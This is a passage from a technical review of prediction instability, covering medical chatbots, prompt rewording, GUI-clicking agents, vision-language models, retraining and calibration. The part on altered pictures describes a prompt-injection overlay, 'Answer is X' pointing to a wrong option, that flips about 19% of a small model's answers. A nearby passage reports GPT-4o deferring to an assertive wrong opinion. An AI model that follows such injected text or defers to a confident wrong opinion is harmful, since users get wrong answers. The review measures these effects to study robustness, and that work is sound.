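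GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now old, answered three questions about each version: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come to a clinic, and whether they should have a test or referral. Each model answered three times at a temperature of 0.7, so the published data can be used to calculate a rerun baseline. Thirty-six medical students answered the same questions, with three students for each version.

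The study concludes that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the human readers, while conversations and summaries affected the readers more. The first conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how much the answer on the original version reveals about the answer on the altered one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here a and b are the two answers, and P(a, b) is the share of cases with that pair. Gourabathina and colleagues treat higher mutual information as a sign of more stable decisions. But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are, and the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests. A model that answers "yes" to 2% of cases and never flips has a mutual information of 0.10 (with natural logarithms), which is lower than the 0.19 for a panel of readers that answers "yes" to half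 of the cases and flips on 20% of them. This effect may explain part of the reported difference, and flip rates computed from the published answers would show how much.

The comparison with people has a problem in the other direction, because no student saw two versions of the same case. Differences in answers between versions therefore often partly reflect differences between students, who disagreed a good deal even about identical text (Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The student results also need a baseline, which is how often two students disagree about the same version.

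### Whether the right advice stayed the same

A one-pixel shift leaves the content of a photograph alone, but changing words can easily change the medical facts:

- **Gender:** Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases that involved pregnancy or conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer. Sex still affects the right advice for other complaints. Burning on urination, for instance, is more often a simple bladder infection in a woman than in a man, who is more likely to need tests.
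- **Uncertain phrases:** the instructions asked for words such as "maybe" and "sort of". A patient who "maybe" fainted has given weaker evidence than one who fainted, and a careful doctor might respond differently.
- **Colourful phrases:** the added words included "really" and "very". A very bad headache is a more serious symptom than a bad headache.
- **Conversations and summaries:** the simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so any fact that the doctor did not ask about disappeared.

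Typing errors need the same check. Two swapped letters in "headache" are harmless, but a missing "no" in "no chest pain" reverses the symptom.

The students' answers give some evidence on the last item in the list. When the students read conversations or summaries, they recommended fewer tests and more care at home, which suggests that those versions had lost or softened some of the facts. If so, the models' steadier answers are not clearly a strength, because the best advice may change when there is less information.

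*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older model, became less accurate when the prompt assertively stated someone else's opinion. A wrong opinion does not change the patient's diagnosis, but doctors also give weight to a confident colleague's view, so the experiment tests deference to others as much as instability.

The best check would be to show both versions of a case to several clinicians and drop every pair for which they would give different advice.

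### Rewording the instructions

Hospitals that use the same model often write their own prompts for it. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a prompt changes what a model extracts from medical records. They work for Century Health, which sells a system for extracting such data. The three tasks were deciding whether a patient's record contains what a doctor's request needs, judging whether another model's response to such a request is correct, and choosing the documented type of multiple sclerosis from six labels.

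For each prompt, a language model wrote three paraphrases, and the flip rate is the share of answers that differed from those under the original wording. The team then compared two ways of improving prompts automatically. In both, a language model proposes new prompts after seeing cases that went wrong, and the program keeps the best one. The first way looks only at accuracy. The second maximises

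J = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

The table gives averages over three repetitions on 50 cases. In each cell, the first figure is for accuracy alone and the second for the joint objective.

| Task and model | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Request: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% → 4.7% | 82.7% → 78.7% |
| Request: Llama-4 Maverick | 30.9% → 3.6% | 63.3% → 52.7% |
| Request: GPT-OSS-20B | 24.9% → 24.2% | 65.3% → 64.7% |
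| Response: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% → 1.8% | 68.0% → 65.3% |
| Response: Llama-4 Maverick | 22.9% → 16.9% | 60.7% → 57.3% |
| Response: GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3% → 26.2% | 58.0% → 53.3% |
| MS type: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.3% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 84.0% |
| MS type: Llama-4 Maverick | 22.0% → 19.6% | 76.7% → 68.0% |
| MS type: GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1% → 15.6% | 87.3% → 88.0% |

Flip rates under the accuracy-only prompts ranged from 7.3% to 45.3%. The highest is close to the 50% expected from random answers to a two-way question. Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't report how often answers changed when the same prompt was rerun, so some of these flips may not have been caused by the wording. They also don't report checking that the paraphrases kept the meaning. In the MS task, two of the labels are "not documented" and "unknown", and a small change in the instructions could legitimately change which of them applies.

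The joint objective lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine rows, but it also lowered accuracy in seven. The largest improvement, for Llama-4 Maverick on doctors' requests, is also the most doubtful. Flips fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but accuracy fell to 52.7% on a yes-or-no question. A prompt that made the model always answer "yes" would never flip, and if half of the right answers were "yes", it would have J = 0.25. The winning prompt also has J = 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the accuracy-only prompt, so the objective can't distinguish this result from a constant answer. Publishing how often the model gave each answer would show whether it was always giving the same one.

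The result for Haiku on judging responses is more encouraging, since flips fell from 8.9% to 1.8% while accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Even there, the team seems to have chosen the prompts and scored them on the same 50 cases, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. A developer who uses this method should give accuracy more weight than stability, or set a minimum accuracy.

### Clicking on altered web pages

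Some vision-language models operate a computer by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three such models in *GUI-Perturbed*, each with about seven billion parameters, on 390 steps from real websites. They altered each page in three ways: they restyled it and reordered the buttons, set the browser zoom to 70%, and made the text smaller. They ran each model with and without written reasoning, and with both direct instructions, which name the target, and relational ones, which describe its position, such as "the button above 'Email'".

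This gives 12 combinations and 4,680 pairs for each change. A pair counts as a flip if the click hit the target on one version of the page and missed it on the other.

| Change to the page | Flips | Hit to miss | Miss to hit | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 698 (14.9%) | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points |
| Zoom of 70% | 726 (15.5%) | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points |
| Smaller text | 500 (10.7%) | 267 | 233 | 0.7 points |

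Changes in style and zoom flipped about the same number of predictions. Accuracy fell more than four times as much with zoom, because the style changes corrected almost as many predictions as they made wrong.

The true rate of changed clicks is probably higher than the rate in the table, which does not include moves from one wrong button to another. This matters most for relational instructions, where the models clicked the target on only 35% to 66% of the unaltered pages.

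Wang and colleagues took unusual care to keep the right answer the same. Their program located the target again after each change, and people reviewed every step, keeping only those where the target was correct and the instruction unambiguous on all four versions of the page. For relational instructions, however, the program chooses the landmark, the nearest clickable element, after it has altered the page. When the buttons change places, the landmark may change too, and the model then receives a different instruction as well as a different picture. This may partly explain why flip rates under the style change were 19% to 22% for relational instructions, compared with 9% to 11% for direct ones.

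Training on altered pages did not help here. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models, UI-TARS-1.5, on 6,500 and then about 25,000 such examples, adjusting only a small set of added weights (0.042% of the total). No mix of examples raised average accuracy, and the larger set lowered it. On zoomed pages with direct instructions, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. Training on ordinary examples from other datasets also hurt accuracy, so the problem may be the training method rather than the altered pages. The method rewarded only correct clicks. Unlike the stability training that Cidon and colleagues used on phone photographs, it did not penalize the model for treating two versions of a page differently.

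### Altered pictures

*Same Answer, Different Representations* covers more ordinary changes to pictures. Its main experiment tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions from the SEEDBench benchmark, in four runs with 3,500 different pictures each. The table gives the flip rate over all altered copies and the any-flip rate over pictures.

| Change | Copies that flipped | Pictures that flipped at least once |
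|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Scaling | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Scaling and padding | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Text that names an answer | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Random text | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Empty box | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| All of the first six | 7.9% | 37.6% |

The published counts imply about 24 altered copies of each picture. If every copy had flipped independently with a chance of 7.9%, 86% of the pictures would have flipped at least once, but only 37.6% did. Most pictures never flipped, and the rest flipped on an average of about five of their 24 copies.

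The 19.2% requires even more caution. The overlay was a box with a sentence such as "Answer is X", where X was always an option the model had not chosen. The paper describes this as prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material a model reads. The sentence does not change the right answer to the question, but no camera or messaging app would add it by accident. Two control overlays, an empty box and random letters, flipped 4.3% and 6.4% of copies, so about 13 of the 19.2 points are due to what the sentence says.

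This design also explains why the overlays corrected more answers (881) than they spoiled (685). When the model's original answer was wrong, one of the three other options was correct, so one overlay in three pointed to the correct answer. Shifts and rotations contain no such hint, but they still changed answers in both directions. Shifts, for example, corrected 618 answers and spoiled 694.

The shifts may sometimes change the right answer, although the paper assumes they don't. They are cyclic, so whatever leaves the picture on one side comes back on the other. A question about what is on the left of the picture could then have a different answer.

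Larger models were not more stable. The any-flip rate was 47.1% for Gemma-3-4B and 67.1% for Gemma-3-12B, although the larger model was 6 points more accurate. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B had the lowest rate of the eight models, 19.9%, but answered only 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. This is another case where stability is a poor indicator of quality.

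Newer and much more accurate models also changed their answers. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made physics pictures slightly brighter or darker, by about half a photographic stop. They report flip rates of 9.6% for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

These rates are the share of questions for which the answer changed on at least one of 15 altered copies. This follows from the published counts, in which GPT-5.5 had 41 flips, or 9.6% of about 427 questions rather than of 6,400 copies. The flip rate for a single copy could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 9.6% for GPT-5.5, and from 1.4% to 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

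The rerun baseline matters a great deal with 15 tries, because even a 0.7% chance of a changed answer on each run of an identical picture would produce at least one change on about 10% of questions. Jung and colleagues used greedy decoding for the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, and a repeat of one full experiment reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly, so exposure must have caused those models' flips. The repeat did not cover GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and sampling alone could account for many of their flips.

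### Changes inside the model when the answer stays the same

A model can give the same answer to an original picture and an altered one but process them differently. A network represents its input internally as long lists of numbers, called hidden states or embeddings. *Same Answer, Different Representations* compares these lists for the two pictures using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Just before the model began its answer, the average similarity was 0.989 for shifted pictures and 0.866 for pictures with text that names an answer.

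The paper compares how far each change moves a picture's embedding with the distance between the embeddings of two unrelated pictures. In one set of measurements, shifting the picture moved the embedding by 4% of that distance and overlaying text moved it by 78%, yet about four-fifths of the answers stayed the same under the overlay. The paper calls this hidden instability. According to the paper, a test that checks only answers would count these pictures as safe, even though a slightly different change might flip their answers.

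The 78% is probably too high for this argument because it comes from embeddings of answers that the model wrote freely, so it includes ordinary differences in wording. The paper bases its own conclusions on embeddings from before the answer. A large movement can also be appropriate, since a picture with a sentence across it contains something new that a good model should represent. To show that the movement is dangerous, one would have to find that when a picture has a large movement but an unchanged answer, the model's answer flips more often under further changes.

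Jung and colleagues provide some evidence that how far a perturbation moves the hidden state does not determine whether the answer flips. Perturbations that flipped the answer moved the hidden state by 15.2 units on average, compared with 15.6 for those that did not. The directions of the movements differed, and the team based a remedy on that difference.

### Flip-direction steering

When a model reasons at length, one changed word in its reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a model's reasoning about two nearly identical robot pictures was the same until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and the final answers then differed. The texts usually split where the two likeliest tokens had similar probabilities. The gap between them was below 0.3 at 93% of these points, compared with 12% of other points.

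Their method, flip-direction steering, works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of an original picture and an altered copy that flips the answer.
2. For each pair, subtract the original's hidden state from the copy's, at the last token of the prompt.
3. Find the eight directions that account for as much of these differences as possible. They form the columns of a matrix U.
4. When the model answers a question about a new picture, watch the gap between its two likeliest tokens. If it falls below 0.3, replace the hidden state h with h − αUUᵀh, which shrinks the part of h that lies along the eight directions. The strength α is 0.5 or 1, depending on the setting.
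5. Stop when the gap rises above 0.7.

The method does not retrain the model, and it adds an estimated 8% to the computation for generating the answer. It requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 don't have. It also requires new directions for each model, dataset and kind of change, and finding the pairs for all the tests took 352,970 runs.

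Jung and colleagues tested two models on nine combinations of dataset and input change, covering physics questions, robot scenes and medical images. Steering restored the original answer for 44% to 67% of the altered copies on which the answer had flipped. It also changed some stable answers. The models kept their original answers on 70% to 94% of unaltered pictures, and on 69% to 94% of copies on which the answer had not flipped. By the harmonic mean of these three percentages, steering beat the best of three earlier methods in all 18 tests, by 2.8 points on average. Because steering is designed to restore the model's original answer, the restored answer was sometimes wrong.

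Whether this is worth using depends on how common flips are. Let p be the share of altered copies that flip without steering, F the share of those that steering restores, and N the share of the other copies that keep their answer. Steering restores pF of all copies and disturbs (1 − p)(1 − N), so it brings a net gain only if

p > (1 − N)/(1 − N + F)

The most favourable test used Qwen3-VL-8B on robot pictures with a smudged lens. Steering preserved 94.0% of unflipped answers (N) and restored 66.3% of flipped ones (F), so the share of copies that flip (p) must exceed 8.3% for steering to restore more answers than it moves away from the original. Only 15.4% of those pictures flipped on any copy, so on average more than half of the copies of each fragile picture would have to flip. For Gemma-3-12B on physics pictures with altered exposure, p must exceed 38%. In most practical settings, steering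 would probably move more answers away from the original than it restores.

This calculation may be too harsh, because it compares steered answers with unsteered ones. A hospital that adopted the method would steer every answer, so it would care whether the steered answers to the original and the copy agree. The three percentages don't determine how often they agree, but the same experiment could measure it.

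## How retraining, calibration and uncertainty measures compare

The experiments in the earlier sections test one trained model on two versions of an input. Retraining studies instead keep the patient's data fixed and train the model again. If the resulting models disagree about a patient, the predicted label depends partly on which people happened to be in the training data, or on random numbers used in training.

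### Training on another sample of patients

Riley and Collins propose a classification instability index, which estimates how likely a patient's classification is to change if researchers develop the model from another sample of the same size. Researchers can rarely collect hundreds of new samples, so they imitate them by bootstrapping:

1. Develop the original model on a dataset of N patients and classify each of them.
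2. Draw N patients at random from the same dataset, with replacement. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Develop a new model on this sample in exactly the same way, including any automatic choice of variables and settings.
4. Use the new model to classify everyone in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

The index for patient i is the share of the B bootstrap models that disagree with the original one:

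index = (1/B) Σ_b 1[ d_b(xᵢ) ≠ d(xᵢ) ]

Here d is the original model's decision and d_b is the decision of bootstrap model b. The formula is the same as for a per-input flip rate, except that it uses retrained models instead of perturbed copies of the input.

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, calculated the index with data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart-attack treatments in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients died within 30 days. They estimated each patient's risk of death within 30 days using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, and classified patients as high-risk if their estimated risk was above 0.1. When they developed the model on all patients, the index was small except for people whose estimated risk was very close to 0.1. When they used only 500 patients, some people with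 an estimated risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model. Bootstrap estimates for a person at 0.2 then ranged from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the full dataset.

This did not show up in the AUC, the usual measure of performance. The small-sample model scored 0.82 on its own data, slightly higher than the full model's 0.80, and 95% of the bootstrap models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

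Instability depends on how a model is trained as well as on the amount of data. Riley and Collins trained random forests on 752 of the GUSTO-I patients. With the software's default settings, a patient's estimated risk differed by 0.047 on average between the bootstrap models and the original. When they limited each tree to three levels of splits, the difference fell to 0.019, the same as for a penalised logistic regression.

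For very flexible models, the index probably overstates the instability for new patients, because it tests the models on patients from their own training data. A random forest with default settings can nearly memorise these patients, so its estimate for a patient may change a lot when a bootstrap sample leaves that patient out. New patients are never in the training data, so their estimates don't change for this reason. Testing the retrained models on separate patients avoids the problem.

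### New samples and new random seeds

Miller and Blume trained each kind of model 100 times under two conditions and tested the models on a separate set of 10,000 cases. In the first condition, they drew a new training sample of 500 or 5,000 cases for every model. In the second, they kept the sample the same and changed only the random seed, which sets a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

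They report two figures for each test case. The prediction interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 100 estimated risks. The decision flip rate is the share of pairs of models that disagree about the decision. Because the flip rate compares pairs, it is about 32% when a fifth of the models disagree with the rest. In the same case, the index of Riley and Collins is 20% if the original model agrees with the majority.

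The table shows results for simulated cases with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the threshold of about 0.53. In each cell, the first figure is for 500 training cases and the second for 5,000. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a training method that adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data.

| Model | Weights | Interval width, new samples | Interval width, new seeds | Flip rate, new samples | Flip rate, new seeds |
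|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 0.260 → 0.081 | 0 → 0 | 30.4% → 10.4% | 0% → 0% |
| Logistic regression with SGD | 6 | 0.240 → 0.114 | 0.083 → 0.105 | 27.5% → 13.0% | 5.9% → 10.1% |
| Logistic regression with polynomial terms | 21 | 0.407 → 0.130 | 0 → 0 | 39.0% → 16.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 281 | 0.389 → 0.128 | 0.107 → 0.069 | 36.9% → 14.0% | 7.6% → 5.0% |
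| Neural network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 0.491 → 0.154 | 0.137 → 0.093 | 39.8% → 15.5% | 6.2% → 6.9% |

With new samples of 500 training cases, all five models had an average accuracy between 72.4% and 73.8%, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer one. But the two-layer network's estimates for the same case were spread over nearly half of the possible range, almost twice the spread for plain logistic regression.

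Miller and Blume conclude that neural networks are much less stable than logistic regression. Their results support this for plain logistic regression. But when logistic regression included polynomial terms, its predictions flipped about as often as the two-layer network's, although it has 21 weights and the network has 33,841. The simulated data also came from a logistic regression model, which probably favoured the plain version.

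They also describe the variation from random seeds alone as comparable to the variation from new samples. This is an exaggeration for the two-layer network. With 500 training cases, the intervals from new seeds were 28% as wide as those from new samples, and with 5,000 cases they were 60% as wide. The description fits logistic regression with SGD much better, since the widths for that model were 0.105 and 0.114 with 5,000 cases. But that model has only six weights, and its developer could remove the seed variation completely by switching to a deterministic training method, as the first row shows. The seed results come from a single training set of each size, so another set might have given somewhat different figures.

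Flips were rare away from the threshold. For the two-layer network with new samples of 500, the decision flip rate was 39.8% for true risks between 0.4 and 0.5, 12.7% between 0.3 and 0.4, and 2.2% between 0.2 and 0.3.

In the GUSTO-I data, wide intervals and frequent flips occurred in different patients. The threshold was about 0.07, close to the overall death rate, and the neural network's estimates varied most for patients at high risk. If one model put a patient's risk at 0.3 and another at 0.6, both estimates would be far above 0.07, so the doctor would make the same decision with either model, although the patient would hear a very different prognosis. Miller and Blume consider the GUSTO-I models comparable partly because their accuracy was similar. This is weak evidence, since a model that predicted survival for every patient would be 93% accurate.

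Models trained on health records show a similar pattern. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained the same deep-learning models repeatedly on the same records and found that results for individual patients could differ significantly while overall performance stayed stable.

### Averaging over several models

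One remedy for the arbitrariness of a single training run is to train many models and average their scores. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, tested this on models that assign a cause of death from interviews with relatives. To measure instability, they removed one training case at a time, retrained, and compared each new model's answer with the original's. This changes the training data much less than bootstrap sampling, which leaves out more than a third of the cases, so their figures aren't comparable with those from GUSTO-I. Retraining instability depends on how much of the training data changes, just as instability under noise depends on the size of the noise.

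Averaging models trained on random subsets of the data made unstable classifiers considerably more stable. But it could make stable classifiers less stable, because an average over a finite number of random subsets depends on which subsets were drawn. Averaging more models reduces this randomness, but slowly.

Averaging doesn't help a case whose average score lies at a boundary. For such cases, Edelhertz and colleagues examine a rule that returns every label that could plausibly have come first. The model might then answer "malaria or pneumonia" both before and after a small change in the training data, instead of changing from one to the other. A model that always returns the full list of causes gets a perfect score under all three of their definitions of instability, so a study that uses this rule should also report how long the lists are.

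### Noise and retraining as separate problems

A model can be stable under changes to its input but unstable under retraining, or the reverse. Suppose two clinics call a patient "positive" if a single blood measurement is above 55, a cut-off that researchers estimated from earlier patients. One patient's true level is 60.

The first clinic has a precise laboratory test, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Its cut-off comes from a small study, and the cut-offs from other studies of that size would vary around 55 with a standard deviation of 10. The second clinic has a cheap test with a standard deviation of 10, but its cut-off comes from a very large study and would vary with a standard deviation of only 1. If all these errors follow normal curves, the flip-rate formula for a linear classifier gives the chance that this patient's label changes:

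| Clinic | New measurement, same cut-off | Same measurement, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Precise test, small study | less than 1 in a million | 31% |
| Cheap test, large study | 31% | less than 1 in a million |

The first clinic could measure the patient ten times and get the same label every time, but that label would still depend heavily on chance, so the clinic needs a larger study. A larger study would not help the second clinic, which should repeat the measurement or buy a better test.

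Noise affects every measurement, but retraining changes patients' labels only when the clinic replaces its model, for example through a software update. Many labels can then change on the same day.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of patients with an estimated risk of 20% should have the disease. Checking calibration requires the true outcomes, but counting how often predictions change under small random changes to the input does not.

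A well-calibrated model can still change its labels often when its input changes slightly. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.51, and 510 of them are ill, which matches the score. If input noise then raises or lowers each score by 0.02 with equal probability, about half of the patients drop to 0.49, and with a threshold of 0.5 their labels change. Calibration is still good, because about 51% of the patients at each new score are ill, which is within two percentage points of both 0.49 and 0.53.

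A model can also be badly calibrated even if its labels never change. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.99, but only 600 of them are ill. It is wrong about 400 people, but changing the scores by 0.02 would not change any label.

Recalibrating a model doesn't necessarily change how often its predictions flip. Developers usually recalibrate with an increasing function g, which replaces each score f(x) with g(f(x)) and keeps the patients in the same order. If they also move the threshold from τ to g(τ), every original and perturbed score stays on the same side of the threshold as before recalibration, so the flip rate doesn't change. If they leave the threshold at τ, different patients will be near it, and the flip rate can rise or fall.

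Calibration is more closely connected to retraining. Riley and colleagues warn that when estimated risks vary a lot between bootstrap models, the model is more likely to be miscalibrated for new patients. The developers may not notice, because a model usually looks well calibrated on its training data. Riley and colleagues recommend plotting the calibration curves of all the bootstrap models on one graph. For GUSTO-I, the curves nearly coincided when the models were trained on the full dataset, but spread widely when they were trained on 500 patients.

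A model can have good calibration and zero instability without being useful. For example, a model that gave every GUSTO-I patient a risk of 7% would have both.

### Whether uncertainty predicts flips

If a model's uncertainty about an input predicted whether its answer would flip, a clinic could find fragile answers without making perturbed copies of the input. Uncertainty might predict flips because when the margin between the top two scores is small, a small change in the scores can flip the answer.

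In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested eight estimates of uncertainty on 12 vision-language models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, from MRI scans to microscope slides. They made two altered versions of each question. One added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer, and the other replaced the right answer with that option.

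Only the first is a perturbation in the sense used here. The second changes the correct answer, so a good model should change its answer too. A "flip" in this test means that the model answered the original question correctly and the new one wrongly.

The table shows how well three of the estimates, measured on the original question, separated the correct answers that later became wrong from those that stayed correct. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each cell gives the figure for Qwen2.5-VL-72B first, then the one for GPT-4.1-Mini. Both models are well behind the best current ones.

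| Estimate of uncertainty | Option added | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen letter | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.65, 0.63 |
| Agreement among ten sampled responses | 0.77, 0.67 | 0.59, 0.56 |
| Spread of the responses' embeddings | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.58, 0.53 |

The simplest estimate, which needs only one response, did best. Results for the other models were more mixed. Of the 96 combinations of model and estimate, 2 were close to or below the baseline when the new option was only added, and 12 were when it replaced the right answer. Estimates based on embeddings were below the baseline for three of the models.

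An AUC of 0.80 is useful but far from reliable. According to the published baselines, about 25% of Qwen's correct answers became wrong when the option was added. If the uncertainty scores of the stable and flipped answers follow normal curves of equal width, reviewing the most uncertain 31% of the originally correct answers would catch about 64% of the flips, but about half of the reviewed answers would be stable. Fazla and colleagues also conclude that the signal isn't yet strong enough to predict individual flips.

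Accuracy again did not reflect all of the changes. Qwen answered 47.0% of the original questions correctly, so losing a quarter of those correct answers should have lowered its accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, but it fell by only 6.8. If both figures describe the same answers, about 5% of all answers must have changed from wrong to right.

Random sampling may explain part of the link between uncertainty and flips, since the questions on which repeated responses disagree are also the ones whose answers change between identical runs. Measuring how often answers flip when the same input is rerun would show how large this part is. The analysis also covers only answers that were initially correct, and a clinic doesn't know which answers those are.

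A poorly calibrated estimate can still predict flips. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the probability of the chosen letter differed from actual accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average, but its AUC for flips was 0.77. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when all the probabilities are far too high, as long as the answers that flip tend to get lower ones.

Uncertainty was much less useful for flagging wrong answers after the question changed. When the right answer was missing, accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points across models, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match. A clinic that sent only uncertain answers to a doctor would have missed many of these errors. The estimates were also least informative where the models were weakest. Qwen was right about 69.3% of the MRI scans and 32.3% of the tissue slides, and on the slides no estimate separated right answers from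 wrong ones much better than guessing.

An answer with low uncertainty can also flip. For some of the phone photographs, a network was very confident with one phone and unsure with another. Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable way to choose which inputs to test first, but it can't replace the test.

### Measures that use the score

A flip rate counts only score changes that cross the threshold. In *The Analysis of the Expected Change in the Classification Probability*, Yang, Liu and Bilgic (2023) estimate how much the probability of each input's predicted label changes on average under small perturbations, whether or not the label flips. They use a formula derived from the size of the noise.

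A simple approximation shows how such a formula can work. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and small enough for the score f to change in a nearly straight line, the average size of the change is about

0.8 × σ × ‖∇f(x)‖

where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness of the score at x, or how fast it changes in the direction of fastest change. Two pictures may both have a score of 0.90, but if the steepness is 0.1 for one and 1 for the other, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the first score by about 0.008 and the second by about 0.08. The second prediction is more fragile although the model is equally confident in both.

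Yang and colleagues report that their measure could distinguish robust from fragile labels even when the model predicted all of them with high confidence. The measure was almost always higher for corrupted pictures than for the originals, and it was lower for models trained to resist adversarial attacks.

A score-based measure can also show a problem before any label changes, such as when a score drops from 0.95 to 0.55. But it requires access to the scores, and its value depends on their scale. Dividing every log-odds by 3, a common kind of correction for overconfidence, turns 0.95 into 0.73 and 0.55 into 0.52. This shrinks the drop from 0.40 to 0.21 without changing any labels. A doctor also can't tell from a change in the score alone whether the diagnosis would be different.

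Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Table2Image*, combine the score and the label in a measure that they call decision-aware prediction instability. For two sets of class probabilities p and p′, the distance is

- 1 if the predicted labels differ
- ½ Σ_c |p_c − p′_c| if the labels are the same

With two classes, the second line is just the difference between the two scores. The measure treats three changes in the score, with a threshold of 0.5, as follows:

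| Change in score | Counted by the flip rate | Change in probability | Decision-aware distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 → 0.49 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.95 → 0.55 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 → 0.02 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

The decision-aware distance records large drops in score that leave the label unchanged, which the flip rate ignores. But it counts every changed label as 1, so it can't distinguish a flip between nearly tied labels from a complete reversal. Its average over many inputs also doesn't show how many labels changed. An average of 0.10 could mean that 10% of the labels flipped and no other score moved, or that no label flipped and every score moved by 0.10. The average is only an upper limit on the flip rate, so it would be clearer to report the flip rate and the average change in score separately.

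Lee and colleagues tested the measure on 16 tabular datasets by adding columns of random numbers, up to a fifth as many as the real columns. They drew these columns three times and compared the predictions with one another, not with predictions from the clean data. They also added the noise columns to the training data, so the measure combines the effects of noise and retraining. The average distance was 0.081 for two older methods, support vector machines and XGBoost, 0.114 for their own neural network, and 0.127 and 0.138 for two other networks. As in many of the earlier comparisons, the most stable models were not the most accurate. Under this noise, support vector machines had the lowest accuracy of the five, at 82.8%, and Lee and colleagues' own network had the highest, at 86.3%.

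### Changing the assumed probabilities

In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) ask how wrong a classifier's estimated probabilities could be before its prediction changes. They change neither the input nor the training data. They work with generative classifiers, which estimate a joint probability p(c, f) for every combination of a class c and a set of features f. For a given patient, the classifier picks the class with the highest joint probability.

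They mix the estimated distribution with another one:

(1 − ε)p + εp*

Here p* can be any distribution at all, and ε is its share of the mixture. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some choice of p* changes it. This has a short solution:

1. The most damaging p* puts all of its probability on the patient's features together with the runner-up class.
2. Let D be the joint probability of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up. After mixing, the predicted class leads by (1 − ε)D − ε.
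3. The lead disappears when ε = D/(1 + D).

The robustness measure ε differs from uncertainty. Suppose that 3% of all people are ill and have a particular patient's combination of symptoms, while 1% are healthy and have the same combination. The classifier predicts "ill" with a probability of 75%, and ε is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. For a second patient with a much rarer combination, the corresponding figures are 0.03% and 0.01%. The classifier again predicts "ill" with a probability of 75%, but ε is only about 0.02%. An uncertainty estimate based on the probability of the predicted class is the same for both patients, but the smaller ε indicates that the second prediction is far more fragile. This makes sense because the training data probably contained few people with those symptoms.

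With many features, every exact combination is rare, so ε is close to zero for everyone. Detavernier and De Bock also define a version for naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that features are independent within each class. This version mixes a share ε into the probability of each class and of each feature separately, so it depends less on how rare the whole combination is.

In experiments, both versions remained good at identifying unreliable predictions when the classifier had little training data, or when the test data came from a different distribution. The usual uncertainty measures got worse in both situations. This is encouraging for a hospital that uses a model developed elsewhere, but the evidence comes from simulated data with four features and three classes. The formula also doesn't apply directly to most neural networks, because they estimate only the probability of a class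 given the input.

Like adversarial robustness, the measure is based on the worst case, but it covers possible errors in the model's probabilities instead of changes to the patient's data. It therefore doesn't directly measure how the prediction changes when the same patient has a slightly different blood pressure at the next visit.

### The measures side by side

The retraining measures in the table need outcomes to train the models but not to count disagreements.

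| Measure | What varies | What stays fixed | True labels needed? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction instability | Input, at random | Model | No | Repeated errors; size of score changes |
| Probabilistic robustness, judged by the correct label | Input, at random | Model | Yes | Whether the model was already wrong |
| Adversarial robustness | Input, by search | Model | Usually | How often ordinary changes cause flips |
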